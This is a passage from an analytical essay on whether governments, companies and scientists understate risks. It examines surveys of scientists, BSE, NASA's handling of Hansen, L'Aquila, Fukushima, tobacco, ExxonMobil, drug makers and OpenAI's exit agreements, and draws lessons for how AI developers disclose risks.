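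Later measurements have not settled whether climate scientists soften their findings. The IPCC's mid-1990s sea-level projections were "remarkably accurate", according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The best estimate was a rise of 8 centimetres and satellites measured 9, although the IPCC had put the contribution of melting ice sheets 2 centimetres too low, according to heise online's *Climate change*. But Arctic warming between 1979 and 2021 exceeded every result in one respected set of model runs, an article in Scientific American reports. A preliminary study described by Pielke in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* finds that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers make more extreme claims than the reports they summarise.

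More data of this kind may not help much, because a projection that turns out too low shows that scientists were wrong, not that they believed something worse than they wrote. The interviews with Harris and with Jonathan Shanklin, who thought the scientists' best guesses were gloomier than the published figures, come closer to evidence of distortion, but they are the impressions of two people.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

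About half of the people approached for the health surveys did not respond. McCrabb and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming first that none of the authors who didn't respond had experienced interference, and then that all of them had. The same calculation gives equally wide ranges for the other two surveys.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share of respondents | Possible range among everyone approached |
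|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner | Removed sensitive words | 51% | 26% to 75% |
| Kempner | Reframed or dropped studies | 24% | 12% to 62% |
| McCrabb and colleagues | Interference by a funder in one trial | 18% | 9% to 59% |
| Yazahmeidi and Holman | Government suppression over 5.5 years | 21% | about 10% to 64% |

The extremes of these ranges are unlikely, but the lower ends show that at least one in twelve of the people approached in each survey had been affected, if the respondents told the truth. Such a range can't be calculated for the survey by Driscoll and colleagues, because anyone who saw the advertisement could reply. They say their results can't be used to estimate a rate for all ecologists.

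We don't know whether the respondents described events correctly. An agency that asks for a change may think it is correcting an error, and nobody asked the agencies. There was also no comparison group. Researchers often abandon projects for lack of money, time or interest, so Kempner's 17% would be more informative if we could compare it with the figure for similar researchers whose names were not on the list.

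The questions also covered mainly one kind of distortion. Driscoll and colleagues defined improper alteration as a change that downplays or misleads about environmental damage, and they did not separately ask whether anyone had pressed a scientist to make the damage sound worse. A survey designed this way will find a lot of understatement and very little overstatement, however common each really is.

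Applying these results to AI requires a further inference, because most of these scientists worked for universities or governments, on subjects where outsiders can often collect their own data. The closest match to an AI developer's staff is the 47-member industry group in Driscoll and colleagues' study. Most of that group were environmental consultants or worked for non-governmental organisations, so few can have been studying the dangers of a product their own employer sold.

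## What happened when governments wanted the public reassured?

The surveys of scientists recorded only one side of each dispute. Official investigators and courts can also question the people the scientists accuse and read internal messages, so they can sometimes establish what an organisation believed while it was reassuring the public.

### Mad cow disease in Britain, 1986 to 1996

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), soon known as mad cow disease. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. The main reason for optimism was that scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, had apparently never infected anyone.

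For the first half of 1987, officials restricted what the veterinary service could tell outsiders, largely because they worried about exports. The agriculture minister Nick Brown later told Parliament that ministers had known from 24 February 1988 that some civil servants were concerned about a possible link with human health, and had not shared those concerns with the public (Hansard, 2001). Brown, a Labour minister, was criticising a Conservative government, but he was summarising the findings of an independent inquiry led by a senior judge, Lord Phillips.

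In 1988 the British government asked a group of scientists led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to assess the danger of BSE. They reported in February 1989 that it was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. For years ministers repeated the reassurance and usually left out the warning. In May 1990, after a pet cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected ten people.

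The Phillips Inquiry published its 16-volume report in October 2000, after 30 months of work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, it found that the government had not deliberately lied but had run a mistaken campaign of reassurance to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports. Many of those involved could see objectively that there was a risk, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", the inquiry wrote, as quoted in The Independent.

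Phillips nevertheless said that constant reassurance had misled the public. The scientists had warned that they might be wrong, and anyone who left out that warning to keep people calm was telling the public less than he knew, although a minister who sincerely thought beef was safe distorted nothing by saying so.

The inquiry also found that advisory committees had repeatedly watered down their assessments to avoid frightening people, as The Independent reported. The same risk can then be understated twice. A committee that privately puts a danger at 5% might call it "remote", and a minister who reads "remote" might sincerely tell the public that there is no danger.

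Reassurance also weakened the precautions. In 1989 the government banned the brain, spinal cord and some other parts of cattle from human food. Because officials presented the ban as an extra precaution, slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had little reason to think lives depended on it. The inquiry found serious failures in enforcement and said the political desire for deregulation had made them worse.

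By October 2000 the human form of the disease had killed 77 people, and the British total eventually reached 178. Reassurance cannot explain all of these deaths, since many victims probably ate infected meat before anyone recognised the danger. It also failed to protect exports. In 1996 the European Union banned British beef, and the British government destroyed millions of cattle. Britain later gave responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency.

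### NASA's press office and James Hansen

In December 2005 a public radio programme in Boston asked to interview James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate laboratory in New York. Hansen had just told a scientific conference that warming of two to three degrees could raise the sea by 25 metres, and his laboratory had posted data showing that 2005 was the warmest year in a century. The press office at NASA headquarters offered two of his superiors instead, although neither wanted to do the interview. When the programme insisted on Hansen, the office declined. One of its press officers warned Hansen's laboratory of "dire consequences" if he took part.

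The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) draws on interviews with 59 witnesses. It concludes that from autumn 2004 to early 2006 the headquarters press office, which political appointees ran, "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" the climate science it gave the public. The office refused a request for a radio interview with NASA climate scientist James Hansen partly because it feared he would talk about policy as well as science.

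When the refusal became controversial, NASA's leaders blamed George Deutsch, a 24-year-old press officer in his first government job. The investigators concluded that he had been following the orders or wishes of his superiors, David Mould and Dean Acosta. Both men denied receiving an email that recorded their instructions to monitor Hansen. The investigators found it on Acosta's computer, along with evidence that someone using his account had forwarded it to a colleague for advice. They found no trace of it on Mould's computers but thought he had probably received it too.

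Hansen was too well known to silence. He gave about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, including one to National Public Radio. Less prominent scientists depended more on press releases, which the same office controlled.

| What the scientists wanted to announce | What headquarters did |
|---|---|
| Leaks from hydrogen fuel cells could damage the ozone layer (2003) | Cancelled the release while the White House was promoting hydrogen cars |
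| First results on air pollution from the Aura satellite (October 2004) | Postponed the press conference until after the presidential election |
| A Greenland glacier had nearly doubled its speed (2004) | Turned the release into a media advisory, which national news outlets tended to ignore |
| The 2005 ozone hole was larger than in 2004 and the fifth largest on record | Opened the release by saying that the hole was "smaller than in previous years" |

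The sentence about the ozone hole was technically correct, since the hole had been larger in some earlier years, but journalists then asked the scientist why it was shrinking. In the Aura case, three witnesses said that Glenn Mahone, then the head of public affairs, had let a Dutch partner go ahead with publicity before the election because American media were unlikely to cover it. A few days later, the New York Times reported that Mahone denied that anything but normal review had delayed climate releases.

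Scientists and local press officers began to censor themselves. They avoided emphasising climate change in one release on shrinking Arctic ice, but Deutsch still added phrases such as "it could grow back thicker". A local press officer told another scientist that seeking approval for a release linking smog to Arctic warming would be a "waste of time", so they settled for a web article.

This kind of editing even extended to astronomy. In 2006 a career press officer at headquarters cut every reference to our own solar system from a release about dust around a dead star, although the astronomer wanted to show what might happen to the Sun and its planets. NASA's management cited the case in the agency's defence, arguing that no political appointee had edited the release and that the first draft had been alarmist. The NASA Office of Inspector General replied that the officer had made the later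 cuts because the release would not otherwise have got past Acosta.

NASA's climate-related news releases fell from 48 in 2004 to 12 in 2005, while its total fell only from 734 to 681. A witness recalled Acosta complaining in October 2004 that there were "too many" climate releases, but the investigators found no direct evidence that his complaint caused the drop. The figures would look much the same if scientists had stopped trying to get releases issued.

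The officials said they had only been fixing badly written and overly technical drafts. Some evidence supported them. One career press officer agreed that scientists sometimes exaggerated to promote their programmes, and fellow scientists had made some of the edits that authors blamed on politics. Many of the records that could have settled individual cases were missing. The investigators thought political interference the more likely explanation overall, but found no credible evidence that senior NASA or White House officials had ordered it. They could have missed such evidence, because they had no search warrants and the White House science office never answered their requests for further interviews.

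NASA did not interfere with the research itself. When auditors surveyed 287 authors at four of its centres about their scientific publications, none reported any suppression. The public received a diluted version of what specialists could read in full in the journals. Similarly, the Australian ecologists held back far more often with the press than in their papers. NASA adopted a new media policy in 2006, after the New York Times reported Hansen's complaints.

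### The L'Aquila earthquake of 2009

By the end of March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the central Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting larger ones from measurements of radon gas, a method seismologists consider unreliable. After one of his predictions frightened people in nearby Sulmona and no earthquake came, the authorities reported him for spreading alarm.

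Italy's civil protection department then called its commission of experts on major risks to a meeting in L'Aquila. The day before the meeting, the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso, told a regional official by telephone that it was a media operation to reassure the public. The police were recording his calls for another investigation.

The experts met for about an hour on 31 March. They knew the city lay in one of Italy's most dangerous earthquake zones. They thought a major earthquake was unlikely in the near future but said they could not rule one out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had already told a television reporter that the scientific community saw no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the reporter that residents could relax over a glass of wine.

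The claim about energy was wrong. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as one a full magnitude smaller, so it would take about 2,800 tremors of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. An earthquake of that size struck at 3.32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in the area had traditionally slept outdoors after strong tremors. Bereaved relatives testified that the official reassurances had persuaded their families to stay inside that night, although two shocks had woken or alarmed the city a few hours earlier.

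In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. It linked the reassurance to 29 of the deaths. The judge faulted them for assessing the risk superficially and leaving the public with misleading information, though many foreign commentators thought Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. Another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

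Critics of the first verdict feared it would push experts to warn too often. Their reasoning is sound if courts punish only missed disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that one such series of tremors in 500 leads to a major earthquake within a week. An expert who always warns will never face trial for staying silent, but will give 499 false alarms for every correct warning. Residents would soon stop evacuating when warned. This expert is like the one in the earlier example who gains from warning, and whose warnings therefore carry little information.

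Some evidence suggests that the verdict changed behaviour. The head of the risk commission, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned in protest the next day, and other members followed. Three months later, officials passed on a seismologists' warning about a possible stronger shock in the Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany. Thousands of people spent the night outdoors, and the shock did not come. But that doesn't show the warning was excessive, since a justified warning about an unlikely event will usually be a false alarm. Officials also had reason to be more careful after L'Aquila, whatever the courts did.

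The final rulings create less pressure to exaggerate than the first one did. They left only De Bernardinis guilty, who had told people they were safe when nobody could know that. An expert can avoid his mistake by giving a rough probability and admitting what is unknown. A nervous expert can also avoid it by refusing to talk to the public, but that would help only the expert. Giuliani's experience shows that raising an alarm in Italy could also bring legal trouble.

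### Fukushima and the word "meltdown"

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, and over the next few days the fuel in three reactors melted. For two months the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), spoke of "core damage" and avoided the word "meltdown". Its emergency manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of a reactor's core. By 14 March its staff had estimated that more than half of one core was damaged. TEPCO did not disclose that definition until February 2016, when Niigata prefecture, which hosts another of its power stations, was investigating the accident.

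In June 2016, a panel of lawyers appointed by TEPCO reported that a company press officer had handed vice-president Sakae Muto a note during a press conference on the evening of 14 March 2011, and whispered that the prime minister's office did not want him to use the word "meltdown". The instruction had come from TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu. The panel inferred that Shimizu believed the prime minister's office had asked for this, but could not establish who had asked, or in what words. Shimizu told the panel he remembered little about it.

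Naoto Kan, then prime minister, and Yukio Edano, his chief cabinet secretary, both denied giving any such instruction. The panel had interviewed neither of them, a serious gap in an inquiry that partly blamed their office. TEPCO had paid for the panel and would look better if the idea had come from the government.

Shimizu may have received a request that somebody later denied, or he may have guessed that the government didn't want the word used. He could have inferred this without being told. On 12 March a spokesman for the nuclear regulator had told reporters that a core might be melting, and other officials soon took over his briefings. The next day the prime minister's office rebuked Shimizu because TEPCO had released a photograph of an explosion at the plant without telling the office first. The government also licensed TEPCO's reactors, and the company would soon need public money to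 compensate the victims.

Avoiding the word "meltdown" probably had little effect on the evacuation, because the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave by the evening of 12 March. TEPCO also published some estimates of core damage, from which a nuclear engineer could have inferred a meltdown. But people living further away had to decide for themselves whether to leave, and they had a less frank description of the accident to rely on. The omission did lasting damage to public trust, and in 2016 TEPCO's president, Naomi Hirose, apologised and accepted that the public would regard it as a cover-up.

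This episode is the closest of the four to a frontier developer's situation. TEPCO was a private company that knew more about its technology than the government did, and it needed the government's permission to operate. An AI company that softened a warning because it expected officials to dislike hearing it would be doing what Shimizu may have done.

### Orders, press offices, fear of panic and guesswork

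Inquiries can prove an order was given if someone wrote it down, but the people giving these orders preferred to do it verbally. Mould and Acosta gave theirs by telephone, and the evidence survives because a local press chief summarised the conversation in an email. Outright bans also seem to have been rare at NASA. Investigators could confirm only one case, the hydrogen press release, in which headquarters had refused to issue a release in any form.

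A press office can change what the public hears without forbidding anything, and it has legitimate reasons to edit. One way to tell legitimate editing from distortion is to compare the draft with the published version and ask whether the scientist agreed to the changes. In December 2004, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory felt pressured to accept an invented quotation that tied his study of the Indian Ocean to President Bush's plans for space exploration. In response, the laboratory's director required the senior author's full approval for every science release. The next day, headquarters told the laboratory that it would not insist on such additions. Officials evidently drop some demands when a senior person objects, but an author's approval is a weak safeguard if the author is frightened or, like the busy Finnish researchers, reads the final version too quickly.

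A minister who fears a panic may leave out uncertainty about a risk without being ordered or threatened. If he thinks the danger is remote, he may believe that mentioning the uncertainty would do more harm than the danger itself. Strictly speaking, this is not pressure unless he also fears for exports or his own career, as some British officials did. It may be harder to correct than cowardice, because he feels he is acting responsibly.

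Such fears are sometimes justified. In 1976 American health officials warned of a swine flu epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and several hundred of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness. These four episodes cannot show how often governments are wrong to calm people down, because reassurances are usually investigated only when a disaster follows.

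Political pressure leaves the least evidence when staff guess what their superiors want. At NASA, only an interview with the press officer revealed why a mention of the Sun had been removed from a press release about a dead star. Nobody had ordered that particular cut, and the release contained no false statement. A government can influence a company in the same way without intending to, and its officials can then truthfully deny having asked for anything. If that happened at TEPCO, Kan's denial and the panel's account of Shimizu's belief could both be correct.

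## What did companies do when their own research showed harm?

A company that learns its product is harmful can misreport what it knows, much as British ministers did when they left out the scientists' warning about beef. It can also try to stop other people from speaking, as NASA's press office did with James Hansen. Researchers can measure misreporting if they obtain a company's internal papers and compare them with its public statements. Silencing is harder to measure, and most of the evidence for it comes from contracts, letters and emails.

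### Tobacco companies asked for more research

By the early 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953 executives of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that the government might act. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that they decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly.

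*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how in 1954 tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed that smoking was dangerous. An American Cancer Society study that year found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The companies also supported research organisations that would call for further studies, which made the science look more disputed than it was. One executive explained, "Doubt is our product." When Congress required a warning on cigarette packets from 1966, the companies lobbied to keep it to a single line and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have added a skull and crossbones.

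Outsiders find it hard to condemn a call for more research, because honest scientists make such calls all the time and they are almost never false. The companies' calls were a distortion because their own research contradicted the doubt they were paying to spread. The public could see this clearly only after lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents.

### ExxonMobil's private and public statements

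In 2015, journalists published internal papers showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning its executives about global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with its rival Mobil in 1999, accused the journalists of cherry-picking and invited people to read all the documents for themselves. Supran and Oreskes, both then in Harvard's history of science department, took up the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). Oreskes had also co-written the paper on climate scientists' habit of caution.

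Supran and Oreskes collected 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) from the New York Times. They coded each relevant passage by whether it expressed acceptance or doubt that global warming is real and caused by humans, then gave each document an overall position. Because some doubts had been reasonable when the company expressed them, they excused doubts about whether the world was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts about the human cause in documents from 1995 or earlier. The IPCC reached its conclusions on the two questions in those years. One of them coded every document. As a check, both separately coded a set of 36 documents, and they agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

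| Type of document | Years | Number | Number taking a position | Share of those accepting human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 1977–1995 | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Speeches, reports and other publications | 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| New York Times advertorials | 1989–2004 | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil told readers that scientists still did not know what part man-made greenhouse gases might play in warming the planet. Another, headed "Unsettled Science" and published in 2000, used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who had reconstructed those temperatures, called the use of his data "very misleading", because one patch of the Atlantic cannot represent the whole planet.

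The 80% figure for internal papers depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 3 of 18 internal papers plainly expressed acceptance of human-caused warming, while 11 expressed both acceptance and doubt and 4 expressed only doubt. The allowance seems fair. Exxon wrote in a 1982 briefing that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming, but it also estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise the temperature by 1.3 to 3.1 degrees. Those statements are compatible, and both were reasonable in 1982.

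A bigger problem is that the table partly compares what Exxon's staff thought in one decade with what Mobil told the public in the next. Nearly all the internal papers predate 1990, while the burst of advertorials expressing doubt about climate science came in 1997. There is more direct evidence from 1995, when Mobil helped write a primer on climate science for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobbying group. The primer concluded that contrarian theories "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account of warming, yet two years later Mobil was telling newspaper readers that the question was open.

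In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes evaluated the quality of the company's science. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos and five journal papers, dated from 1977 to 2003. The company's own scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16, usually with academic colleagues. On average, the projections implied warming of 0.20 degrees a decade, about the same as in independent models of the period.

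Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if its rate of warming was statistically indistinguishable from the rate later observed. Ten of the 16 projections passed (63%), and four of the six that failed had forecast too little warming. Some graphs contained more than one projection, and when each graph or table counted only once, 10 of 12 passed (83%). The researchers also scored each projection on a scale where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no change. The company's own models averaged 72%, while the forecasts that James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

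These results depend on hindsight. Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known that the projection would come true, and a forecast with wide error bars is more likely to be judged accurate than a precise one. The study shows that the company's scientists understood warming about as well as anyone did, but it does not show that its executives believed them. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions". The next year the company's principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-wrote the IPCC summary that attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activity. Raymond said on television in 2005 that the science was "not there to make that determination". He may have believed this, but the public heard his opinion instead of his own expert's finding.

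### ExxonMobil's objections

An ExxonMobil spokesman called the 2017 study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said the company's statements had always matched its understanding of the science, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Study says ExxonMobil misled public about dangers of climate change*. The company also listed more than 50 papers by its scientists as proof that it had hidden nothing. It was largely right about that, and Supran and Oreskes agree that it contributed to climate science. They replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) that they had never accused it of suppressing research. They objected to what it told newspaper readers, few of whom see scientific journals.

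In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, published a comment in the journal that had carried the study. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he objected that the study had used Mobil's advertorials to contradict Exxon's internal papers, and that the campaign group Greenpeace had selected the advertorials. The objection about Mobil is serious, because two rival companies that sincerely disagreed about the climate would produce the same gap between advertorials and internal papers without either distorting anything.

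*Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) cites an internal Mobil report from 1983. The report acknowledged considerable uncertainty, but said that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3 degrees. It also warned that "urgent national concern" about the greenhouse effect might bring restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil therefore knew what mainstream scientists were saying and had identified a commercial reason to hope the public would not become alarmed.

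Supran and Oreskes (2020) responded to the complaint about selection in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* by searching the newspaper's archive and examining 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt and 21% accepted human-caused warming, a slightly narrower gap than in the first study. ExxonMobil ran some of the doubtful advertorials after the merger, including one that dismissed climate models as "not yet capable of predicting Earth's global climate".

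The most detailed criticism came from Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, a specialist in this kind of document analysis. She argued that people who code documents should not know what the researchers hope to find. These coders were "as non-blind as could be imagined", she said in the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. She also pointed out that Oreskes had used Twitter to accuse Exxon of misleading the public two years before the study appeared, according to Legal Newsline. InsideSources reported her criticism that the documents were neither a complete set nor a random sample.

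Supran and Oreskes replied that ExxonMobil had paid for the review to defend itself in lawsuits, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. The payment is a reason to check Neuendorf's arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Supran and Oreskes have commitments too. A Rockefeller family charity helped fund their first study, and both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in those companies.

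Neuendorf was right about the coding. Two coders with the same opinion who agree on 89% of documents have shown that they apply their rules consistently, but they could still share a bias. Coders who did not know the purpose of the study would have been a better test. Her point about sampling also makes the percentage for internal papers less reliable, since 32 leaked or released documents may not be typical of what Exxon's staff wrote. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but anyone can see the contradiction by reading the 1995 primer beside the 1997 advertorial.

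### A thyroid study that a contract kept out of print

A company can use the contract to control research it commissions from outsiders. In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, the leading thyroid hormone pill in the United States, paid Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three competing products. The company hoped to show that Synthroid was better. By the end of 1990 Dong had found that all four worked equally well, which threatened sales of Synthroid, the most expensive of them.

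Dong had signed a contract that barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. The company, which the British firm Boots now owned, spent the next few years attacking her methods. The university investigated and found only minor faults. The Journal of the American Medical Association accepted her paper and scheduled it for January 1995, but the company threatened to enforce the contract. The university's lawyers told the researchers that they would have to defend themselves, and Dong withdrew the paper. A company employee then published a hostile reanalysis of her data in another journal.

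JAMA finally published the study in April 1997, after the Wall Street Journal had reported the dispute and the company had relented. Dong and her co-authors estimated that switching to the cheaper pills could save American patients $356 million a year. Nobody had suggested that Synthroid was dangerous, so the delay cost patients money but probably didn't harm their health. But the company could have used the same clause to block a finding of harm, because it covered any result the company disliked.

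Until 1997, a survey of published trials such as the one by McCrabb and colleagues would have missed this case entirely.

### Pressure on a critic of Avandia

In 1999, John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, suggested at two medical conferences that Avandia, a new drug for controlling blood sugar, might increase the risk of heart problems. SmithKline Beecham, which made the drug, became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) the following year. Investigators for the US Senate Finance Committee later obtained the company's emails and published their findings in *The Intimidation of Dr. John Buse and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2007).

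Executives discussed Buse that June under the heading "Avandia Renegade". In one email, the writer proposed sending him a firm letter and, if he repeated his remarks, complaining to his academic superiors and to the bodies that accredited his teaching. The writer regretted that the company did too little business with the university to threaten it. Tachi Yamada, the head of research, suggested either suing Buse for knowingly defaming the drug or mounting a "well planned offensive" to promote it. He then telephoned Buse's former department chairman.

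Three days later Buse wrote to Yamada, defending his view that Avandia might increase heart problems. He also mentioned "implied threats of lawsuits" and asked Yamada to "call off the dogs". He signed a letter that the company had drafted. The letter said his comments had been taken out of context, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *GlaxoSmithKline Tried to Silence the Scientist Who Exposed the Dangers*. Company staff called it the "retraction letter" and discussed it with financial analysts, who agreed to remove a question mark about heart risks from their assessment of the drug.

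Buse still believed that Avandia might harm the heart, and in March 2000 he said so in a letter to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. In public he stayed silent, and the company softened its approach. By 2002 its staff were considering him as an investigator for a related product. In 2005 he told a colleague privately that the company had intimidated him and that he was embarrassed to have "caved in". He added that he had lacked detailed data and had decided the fight was not worth it. Because he warned the regulator but stayed silent in public, his case is unusually clear evidence of self-censorship.

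GSK at first called the allegation of intimidation "absolutely false" and later said that perhaps it could have handled its interactions with Buse better. Its executives had some reason to be suspicious, since he had also consulted for the makers of a rival drug. They could have answered him with data and pointed out that work. Instead, they threatened to sue and telephoned his superior, which made it risky for him to state his opinion whether or not it was correct.

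Buse's warning about Avandia may have been wrong. In 2007 FDA scientists estimated that the drug had caused about 83,000 extra heart attacks, and the Senate investigators thought that heeding Buse might have prevented some of them. But in 2013 the FDA lifted its main restrictions on the drug, after outside experts re-examined a large trial and found no higher risk of heart attack than with older diabetes drugs. Patients and doctors in 1999 still deserved to hear that a leading specialist was worried, and why.

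The Senate investigators feared a wider pattern. They cited Gurkirpal Singh of Stanford University, who had testified that Merck warned him it would make his life difficult if he kept asking for data on its painkiller Vioxx. Merck later withdrew Vioxx because it increased the risk of heart attacks. These cases show how a company can silence an independent critic, but not how often companies try.

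### Do these cases tell us anything about AI?

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 had vetoed a bill on the safety of frontier models. They cite the tobacco and oil companies to argue that a developer with private knowledge of a risk should not be the only judge of it. They recommend that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders test the models and that the law protect whistleblowers. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

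Their account of the oil industry overstates the evidence. They call the industry's internal evidence "conclusive", although Exxon's early papers were full of caveats. They also say Exxon's researchers modelled warming with "63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the share of projections that passed a test of accuracy.

The history also supports their main recommendation less well than they suggest. Exxon's scientists knew about as much as academics did and published much of it, and the US Surgeon General had publicly linked smoking to lung cancer by 1964. Earlier disclosure of the companies' files would have exposed their insincerity but taught climate scientists little. AI developers have a much larger knowledge advantage, because outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. Dong's study is a better precedent, since its sponsor could block a result that nobody else had.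 Disclosure rules might therefore achieve more in AI than they would have in the oil industry.

Another difference is that researchers in 1954 could count deaths among smokers, while many of the worst AI risks are still forecasts. In mid-2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed scams, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence, and described the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear. The tobacco comparison works reasonably well for harms that researchers can already count. In a March 2026 trial over whether social media is designed to be addictive, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. Kayser-Bril compares this argument to the cigarette makers' call for more research.

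ExxonMobil is a closer match for forecasts about AI, because dangerous warming was also a forecast in 1982. But Exxon could check its estimate against a published range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. AI researchers have no comparable range for the chance of losing control of a future system. Supran and Oreskes could also use the IPCC's conclusions to set a date after which doubt was no longer reasonable. Without such a date, anyone who applied their method to AI developers would have to excuse almost all statements that loss of control is unlikely, including insincere ones.

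Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, whereas several AI companies say publicly that theirs might be. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Kayser-Bril sees talk of catastrophe as another strategy, one that draws politicians' attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that executives including Elon Musk called for a pause in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. That suggests the warnings were convenient, but it doesn't show that the executives disbelieved them. The case against the tobacco and oil companies rests on internal documents, and Kayser-Bril cites none from an AI developer.

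A warning can also be too vague to inform anyone. From 2005 ExxonMobil's advertorials mostly stopped disputing climate science, and 13 of the 15 that accepted warming spoke of its "risk" or "risks". None of them said plainly that humans were causing it. An AI company that warns of "serious risks" but withholds its test results similarly leaves the public uninformed.

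## Can people who work at AI companies say what they think about the risks?

Much of the evidence against the tobacco and oil companies came from internal documents that the public did not see until decades later. AI developers' internal documents are still private, so if a developer believes one thing about the risks and says another, the public will probably learn of it from employees. An employer can use contracts and company shares to discourage employees from speaking out. It can also control what they publish, dismiss them or damage their reputations.

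### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

A contract can stop people from criticizing an AI company even after they leave it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticize the company even if the criticism was true and used only public information. The clause had no end date, and signatories could not reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had earned.

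Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI was privately owned, so staff could usually sell their equity only in sales that the company arranged. OpenAI could therefore also penalise critics by leaving them out of the next sale, even if they kept their equity.

Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and carried his signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clause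 from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where it bound both sides.

The threat of losing equity may have discouraged people from speaking even if Altman was right that nobody lost any. The NIH researchers in Kempner's survey lost no grants, but some still changed what they studied.

The secrecy probably did as much harm as the clause. Until Vox's report, few people outside the company knew that former staff risked a penalty for criticizing it, so the public could easily have been too reassured by their silence.

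On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Burga (2024) covered in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial penalties for it
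- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed

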